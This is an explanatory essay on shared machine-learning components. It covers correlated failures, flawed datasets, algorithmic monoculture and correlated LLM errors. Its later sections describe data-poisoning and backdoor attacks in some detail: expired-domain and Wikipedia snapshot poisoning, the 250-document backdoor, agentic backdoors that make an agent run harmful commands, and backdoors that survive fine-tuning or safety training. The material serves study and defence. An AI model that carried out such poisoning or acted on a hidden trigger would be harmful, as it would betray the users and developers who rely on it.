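Suppose a hundred firms each use a component that has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If every firm has its own component and these fail independently, one firm a year is affected on average. If all the firms share one component, the average is still one, because there is a 1% chance that all hundred are affected.

The difference lies in the spread around that average. Let *n* be the number of firms, *p* the chance that a component is bad, and *H* the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the firms' suppliers. The standard deviation of the number harmed, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is then

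*n*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*H*).

| | A hundred separate components | Ten components, each shared by ten firms | One shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms harmed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Chance that at least one firm suffers | 63% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more suffer | under one in ten million | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred suffer | practically zero | practically zero | 1% |

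With the rough index of 0.05 for developers in 2025, the standard deviation would be 2.2 firms. If all hundred firms used one hub, the standard deviation for a fault in that hub would be 9.9 firms.

A single firm has no reason to care how failures are spread across firms, since its own risk is 1% in every column. The spread matters to insurers, regulators and customers. If one clinic's software fails, its patients can go to another clinic, but not if every clinic's software fails in the same week. Total damage can therefore grow faster than the number of firms harmed. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected damage is about 2 units with separate components and 100 with a shared one.

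Sharing reduces other costs, such as repairs. If a bad component costs $100,000 to trace and correct, and each component has a 1% chance of needing this in a given year, the expected repair cost is $100,000 a year for a hundred separate components. For one shared component it is $1,000, because everyone can install the same fix.

### When popularity changes the risk

The example assumes that a shared component is as likely to be bad as a separate one. That is doubtful for deliberate attacks, because a component with more users is worth more to an attacker. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 and each compromised firm is worth $2,000 to the attacker. The attack is profitable only if more than 25 firms use the component, and with a hundred firms it brings in $200,000.

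Popularity can also pay for defence. If each firm can spend $1,000 a year on checks, a hundred separate components get $1,000 each, whereas a shared one could get $100,000. It may get much less, since each firm can leave the checking to the others. The next table shows how safe the shared component has to be:

| Yearly chance that the shared component is bad | Average number of firms harmed | Standard deviation |
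|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 21.8 |
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A shared component reduces the average harm if its chance of having a flaw is below 1%. But it has to be a hundred times safer than separate components to bring the spread of harm down to theirs.

Popularity is more likely to help with accidental faults, because more people might spot them and mistakes don't become more frequent as a component gains users. But people may not inspect the component until late, as happened with ImageNet's offensive labels for people.

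### Faults in well-known datasets

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked the flagged examples. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets. For the ImageNet challenge's validation set, they estimated about 6%, or roughly 2,900 of 50,000 images.

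ImageNet's makers had found that 99.7% of their pictures were correctly labeled. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the workers had checked for one object at a time. Paullada and colleagues note that the label can therefore name an object in the background. A photograph of a desk with a small mouse on it could pass as "mouse" even though "desk" would be the better label.

Label errors in ImageNet's test set affect everyone who chooses a model by its ImageNet score. Northcutt and colleagues found that the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set rose by about 6 percentage points. Some of the larger model's advantage therefore came from reproducing the label errors.

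ImageNet's categories for people had a different fault. They included slurs because they came from WordNet, which covers the language as people use it. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew public attention to pictures of people under racist and derogatory labels. The ImageNet team then classed 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people as unsafe and set out to remove the roughly 600,000 images in them, about 4% of the database. The fault hardly affected the 1,000-category subset, which has only three categories for people, such as "scuba diver". A ResNet18 pretrained on that subset, like the clinic's, was not trained on the offensive labels.

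The same fault passed from WordNet to 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of 79.3 million thumbnail pictures. The collection's makers searched the web for each of WordNet's concrete nouns and never checked most of the results. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the labels included slurs and that some of the pictures were offensive. The makers withdrew the whole dataset and asked researchers to delete their copies.

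The most serious case is LAION-5B, an index of image links published by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the images. LAION took the index offline and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. That is about one link in 2.5 million, so a user who checked a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly have found none. Child-protection organisations found the links by comparing the index with their own lists of known material.

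### Why a recall rarely reaches everyone

The maker of a free dataset often has no list of users and cannot make them delete their copies, whereas a carmaker that recalls a faulty part usually knows who bought the cars.

In 2014 researchers at Duke University filmed people on campus with eight cameras, without their consent, and released the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across cameras. They took it down in June 2019 after press reports. But Peng later found, according to Paullada and colleagues, that the dataset and versions derived from it could still be downloaded and still appeared in new publications.

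A derived dataset can inherit some of the original's faults and not others. CIFAR-10, which is still one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning, consists of 60,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its makers paid students to relabel the pictures in ten harmless classes, such as ships and frogs, which kept out the slurs in the original's labels, but the photographers still had not given permission. Anyone who withdraws a dataset therefore has to work out which derivatives share the fault, and there is seldom a complete record of them.

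Withdrawing a dataset also does not change the models already trained on it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION-5B, and the Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing versions of it that lack safety measures. The company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for the model in August 2024 without giving a reason, but other accounts uploaded copies. Reliably removing the influence of particular images from the weights would require retraining the model, which few users of a free model can afford.

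Software projects rarely remove a pretrained model once they have added it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted 1,426 changes to pretrained models in the open-source projects they studied. Of these, 88.6% were additions, 8.3% removals and 3.1% replacements. They also followed 451 release lines, which are successive versions of the same software. Developers removed a model at least once in 8.2% of these lines and a library in 35.5%. They mentioned only 17% of the removals in release notes, commit messages or other documents.

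These figures describe routine maintenance, and developers might act faster on an urgent warning. The study also tracked models by name, so it missed corrections published under the same name. A project that always downloads a model's latest version would receive both these corrections and any harmful changes without an edit to its code.

### Monoculture without an accident

In the examples so far, sharing caused harm only when a component was faulty. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the alternatives. They call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop.

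In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. Following one of the paper's ranking models, let a human ranking become half as likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For the algorithm, let the factor be 0.46, which makes it slightly more accurate. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, against 57% for human judgement. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

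| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own judgement | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 6.18 each, when they would have got 6.21 each if neither had used it. Two firms that share a list never hire the candidate at the bottom, even if that candidate is the best. If each firm makes its own list, the second may spot someone the first overlooked. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate judgements.

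The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with two firms where the loss is about 4%, and one with three firms where it is much smaller, from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. They also show that the effect depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. A much more accurate algorithm would raise the quality of hiring even if every firm used it.

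In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) If no candidate has a negative value and each source is more likely to order two candidates correctly than wrongly, firms that choose for themselves get at least half of the best possible total.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. Either other firms have already hired candidates worth at least half of the best total, or candidates worth more than half are still available when the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement take their turns. In the second case, those firms could have got at least as much by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. They chose not to, so they must already be doing at least as well. The firms together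 are therefore guaranteed at least half of the best total. The paper calls this result reassuring, but it still permits a large loss. The small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring, though the candidates in them are invented.

### Whether shared components fail the same people

Firms that build on the same dataset or base model end up with related systems, though these may give different answers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether such systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both should misjudge the same person 1% of the time. If both misjudge the same 4% of applicants, the ratio is 4.

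One experiment on shared data used models trained for two or three related tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance from US census data. The models either all learned from the same people or learned from separate random samples of the same population. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared training data generally, though not always, failed the same individuals more often. When failures were measured by racial group in the census data, shared failures were about as common as they would be if the models failed independently, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the effect.

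The results for shared base models were less consistent. The team trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some from the pretrained model CLIP. Contrary to the team's prediction, the models trained from scratch had the most failures in common. This suggests that CLIP's much larger training set kept the models based on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the CLIP-based models, those with only a new last layer trained shared more failures than those that were fully fine-tuned.

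Neyshabur and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same weights shared more mistakes than two trained from scratch, but their models did the same task. Together, the experiments suggest that reuse can spread a base model's mistakes or correct those of a small dataset. A clinic that trains only a new last layer probably keeps more of the base model's mistakes than one that fine-tunes every layer.

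### Errors in common between separately built models

Using models from different developers may not make errors independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. They asked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
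|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An undisclosed common origin would explain this, but the answers alone cannot prove it.

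Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 firms used randomly selected models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If each firm had instead chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got positions they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest model from each company. The errors of these models were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their higher accuracy more than made up for this.

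Some of the measured agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70%. From these scores alone, we would expect both to be right or both wrong on 58% of the questions. The true figure is 70.5%, even if the models have nothing in common except doing worse on the same questions.

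In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) corrected for the difficulty of the questions in the same two sets. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Two of the three had worked on the earlier monoculture studies.

But their correction can also hide real similarity. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When the team analysed models of only one type, the models appeared independent, and their similarity showed up only after the team added other types. Jo and colleagues conclude that the amount of monoculture depends on the baseline and on which models are compared.

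The same doubt applies to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for correlated estimates, averaging three such models reduces error only as much as averaging 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. However, any sensible forecaster will err in the same direction on a surprising event, so the figure overstates what the models have in common. Spiro found no significant influence of the models on human forecasts, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

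Greater variety among models doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions for individual people. A firm could choose one that its competitors don't use, though it would have to know which ones they use.

The hundred separate components in the arithmetic are an ideal case where ordinary errors are concerned, because models built by different teams can still make the same mistakes. But an attacker who alters one developer's weights does not change another's, even if the two models tend to make similar errors. A clinic that compares the answers of two separately built models is therefore better protected against tampering than against ordinary errors, unless both models learned from the same altered data or reached the clinic through the same compromised account.

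## How a shared dataset can be tampered with

An attacker can alter a public dataset without breaking into its maintainer's computers, because large datasets take their content from websites that other people run. Taking over one of those websites, or editing a public page at the right moment, can be enough. Carlini and colleagues found one weakness in index datasets, which list web addresses, and another in snapshot datasets, which store copies of the content. Without altering any public dataset, they measured how far an attacker could exploit each weakness.

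### New content at an old address

The picture at an address in an index dataset can change after the maintainer lists it, and users can't detect the change from a plain list of addresses. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the same dataset.

The easiest opportunity to tamper with a dataset comes when a website closes. People lease domain names for a limited time, and anyone can take over a name when its lease runs out. Every address under it then leads to the new owner's server. The new owner can replace the pictures but not the captions, which are stored in the maintainer's list.

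In 2022 the researchers looked up the domain names in ten image datasets to see which had expired, and checked which of those a registrar offered for sale. They then calculated what share of the images a buyer could control for $1,000. The table gives seven of the datasets, and its last two columns are lower bounds:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
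|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

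Across all ten datasets, the share was between 0.01% and 0.61%. (The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, which does not match its updated table.) Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

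In 2023, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures at 0.15 cents each. Replacing a picture in a public dataset can cost less than labeling it, since Han and colleagues paid roughly three times as much for a single vote on an ImageNet picture.

The replacement affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every request for a picture with a "not found" message, so nobody received altered content. They counted a download only if requests from one internet address covered at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the six domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of the requests from that address. This rule excludes search engines but also misses users who spread a download over several machines.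 More than 800 downloads met the rule, and an attacker who owned the domains could have altered pictures in all of them. The logs do not show how many of these downloads led to a model that other people use.

### A test with a thousand pictures

Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling some of the pictures in a dataset changes how the resulting model behaves. They used their own copy of LAION-400M to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. They chose ten ordinary pictures and tried to make the model give each a particular wrong label. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images in the dataset, or 0.00025% of the total. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject another ten harmless pictures as unsafe. They replaced only images from expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

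The attack succeeded for 60% of the pictures in the first set and at least 90% in the second. The results come from twenty pictures and a single trained model, because training such a model repeatedly is expensive. Each attack changed the answer for only one picture. That could be enough to get a particular photograph past a filter, but a trigger that works on any picture, such as the white square in the fungus classifier example, can do much more.

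### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is online when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator removes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker makes the edit just before the article is copied.

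The attack depends on predicting when an article will be copied. Wikipedia's program copied the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could estimate this time. The researchers compared old snapshots with the public record of edits and found that such estimates were usually right to within about half an hour. They also found that about a third of the edits that moderators undo stay online for more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia.

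Of the Wikipedias analyzed in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. An attacker could poison an estimated 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, depending on the language. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text.

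The 6.5% is what the timing would allow, but an attacker couldn't expect to reach it in practice. The English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so an attacker would need some 400,000 successful malicious edits, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before that. A few hundred edits would be far more feasible.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger datasets are harder to poison, because the number of documents the attacker has to plant grows with the dataset. A share *f* of *N* tokens requires *fN*/*L* documents of *L* tokens each.

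Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double the usual amount of text.

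With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it did not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which allows a comparison with the older assumption:

| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed at a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
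| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the attacker needs about 1/600 as much poisoned data as the 0.1% assumption implies. A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents, and it is harder to inspect. If all documents had the same average length, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 30% chance of finding a poisoned one in the smallest model's data, but only 1.6% in the largest model's.

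The number probably stays constant because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text adds hardly any examples that counteract the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

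A larger dataset still protects against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality was approximately *Cε*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of bad documents makes up a smaller share of it, so the loss shrinks too. The two results are compatible because Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants general quality to stay high so that nobody looks for a fault.

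### Harder behaviours and later training

Gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to teach a model, and it is more a nuisance than a danger. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, when leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights. Most importantly, the main experiments stopped after pretraining, whereas developers then train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

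Souly and colleagues tried a simplified version of this later training on models that switched to German after the trigger. They added examples in which the model answered German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. This test favoured the defender, though, because the examples directly contradicted the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose such examples.

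A more demanding test appeared in October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a harmful command. The researchers let each agent try every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once:

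| Weights | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived several stages of ordinary training, and it persisted more strongly in larger models. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tasks, so a standard test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor. The percentages would be lower for a single try.

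However, a share of 0.1% is far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare trigger and the largest model, once for each amount. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the end is probably chance. So even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the model rarely produced the harmful command after later training. Hu and colleagues also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as datasets grow.

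Other evidence suggests that larger models may lose more of the poison's effect in fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to prefer one company to its competitor, such as Airbus to Boeing or the reverse, and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The trends may run in opposite directions because a mild preference and a fixed command are very different behaviours. Neither trend can be confidently extended to a model a hundred times larger.

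### From a public comment to a training dataset

Expired domains and Wikipedia supply only a small part of the text that language models learn from. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's dataset for its OLMo models, and most of the rest comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues asked how often text that a stranger leaves in the comments under a web page would end up in such a dataset. To test this without posting anything online, they replaced existing comments with their own text in a local copy of 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had already collected, then put the pages through the same kind of processing that developers use.

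They found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of the pages. On 71.9% of those, the comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then removed all but 5.5% of the remaining pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which automated posting could do. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment system. Many sites require a login, and moderators and spam filters remove some comments.

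The filters reduced the attacker's chances, but mostly by rejecting pages they would have rejected even without the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. This is unsurprising because developers designed the filters to remove badly written or repetitive text, not fluent false statements.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore help against the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but much less against propaganda.

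### Evidence of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains whose owners and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain with more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

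This is weak evidence that no attack had taken place, because it covers only two datasets and the search of the larger one was incomplete. Harmless changes are also so common that they could hide a deliberate one. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its 408 million pictures no longer closely matched the originals.

Google's Elie Bursztein described at least four large attempts by spammers in late 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking masses of spam as legitimate mail. Those reports were private training data, not a shared dataset, but the case shows that attackers will poison a system when they stand to gain from it.

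Artists have openly poisoned training data. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program meant to make it costly for companies to use art without permission. It changes a picture almost invisibly so that an image generator trained on the altered version learns the wrong thing. A maintainer who collects these altered pictures has a poisoned dataset even though nobody has tampered with the index or the websites.

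Propaganda is harder to classify. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, warned in 2025 that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda was publishing millions of articles a year, perhaps to influence language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But chatbots can search the web while they answer, so the test does not show that the claims had entered any training data.

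### Hashes and their price

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If the file changes at all, the code changes too. The maintainer publishes the hash of each picture along with its address. The user's software calculates the hash of whatever it downloads and discards the file if the two codes differ. This stops an attacker who takes over a domain after the maintainer collected the picture. It doesn't help if the picture was already malicious at that time, or if someone altered the maintainer's list.

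Hashes also reject harmless changes. A website that compresses its pictures again or resizes them produces new files that look the same but have different hashes. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset of 2018 | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with an unchanged hash | 1.1 million |

A user who kept only pictures with matching hashes would therefore lose 62% of those still available. The user could keep more by checking perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly and are included in COYO-700M. But an attacker can design a harmful picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so perceptual hashes offer little protection against deliberate changes.

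After the researchers warned them, the maintainers published cryptographic hashes for six datasets: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their server. But checking remains voluntary. The older datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, yet of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

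The large datasets MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, and had no hashes. The comparison includes no later datasets, so practice may have improved since.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a leading security conference objected that the attack reveals no new flaw, because it works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Users have this preference because checking hashes means losing pictures, which immediately leaves a developer with less training data. The benefit is protection from an attack that may never come, and much of it goes to the people who later use the model.

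### Slower snapshots and agreement between sites

Frontrunning poisoning becomes harder if an attacker cannot predict when the snapshot program will reach an article. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so a malicious edit at a random time would then have roughly a

1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%

chance of missing the snapshot. This assumes that the attacker doesn't simply repeat the edit from new accounts.

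Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. According to Carlini and colleagues, moderators undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits that remain by a factor of five. Both measures work less well for articles that few people read and for languages with few moderators. Neither stops an edit that looks correct to a human reader. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

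A general web archive such as Common Crawl is harder to protect, because it has no moderators and no trusted original to check a page against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. This rule would also exclude any pair that appears on only one website, such as a small hospital's captioned pictures of a rare disease.

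## Whether tampering with a pretrained model survives fine-tuning

An attacker can also alter a pretrained model directly, but many users fine-tune a model before using it. If fine-tuning erased every hidden change, a compromised base model would harm only people who used it without fine-tuning, and the fifth premise of the argument would be false. In experiments since 2017, some backdoors have survived fine-tuning almost intact, while others have nearly vanished.

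### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning corrects only the errors that a model makes on the user's own examples. If the clinic downloaded the fungus classifier with the white-square trigger, none of the clinic's photographs would contain the square, so the backdoor would cause no errors for fine-tuning to correct.

But the same weights may also serve ordinary tasks, so training on ordinary pictures can disturb the backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation for a single training step:

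*L*′ ≈ *L* − *η*(*b* · *c*).

*L* is the model's error on the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, so a low *L* means a strong backdoor. *L*′ is the same error after the step, and *η* is the size of the step. The gradients *b* and *c* each contain one number per weight. The numbers in *b* give each weight's effect on the error on the hidden behaviour, and those in *c* give its effect on the error on the user's task. Multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding the results gives *b* · *c*.

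If a model has two weights, *b* is (2, 0) and *c* is (0, 3), the two behaviours depend on different weights, so the product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If *c* is (−1, 3) instead, the product is −2, so *L* rises and the backdoor weakens. If the product were positive, the user's clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

In the three models that Zhan and colleagues measured, the product was negative at first, so clean training began to erode the backdoor. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among versions of one model with a product close to zero, the weakest backdoor worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. But the formula covers only one small step and cannot predict the result of thousands.

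### Traffic signs and keywords

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) presented backdoors as a weakness of the model supply chain. They built a detector for US traffic signs that worked normally unless a sign had a small sticker on it. When the sticker was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector misclassified 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a routine test would not have revealed the tampering. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector misclassified the sign in a photograph.

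They then played the part of a user who downloads a backdoored US model and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. For this test they used a version that gave any sign with a sticker a wrong label. On US signs with the sticker, it was right only 1.3% of the time. After retraining, the results on Swedish signs were:

| Starting model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
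|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy, which matches the gap between the strengthened model and the clean one on signs with the sticker. Without strengthening, the gap was under 9 percentage points. Retraining therefore removed much of the effect, even though the test favoured the attacker. The team retrained only the last three layers, so the units that responded to the sticker, which were in earlier layers, stayed unchanged.

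Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which had 39 models and was then the most popular collection of pretrained models. Twenty-two entries had no hash, so users could not check those files. For another model, the published hash did not match the file. The likely cause was a forgotten update, but none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the idea to language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. After a user had fine-tuned a compromised model to judge the sentiment of reviews or to recognise toxic comments or spam, the attacker could change its answer by adding a keyword to the text, even with limited knowledge of the user's data. Hubinger and colleagues reported a similar result for safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to Zhan and colleagues, models with a backdoor for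 inserting security holes into code still inserted them after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

### Recent experiments

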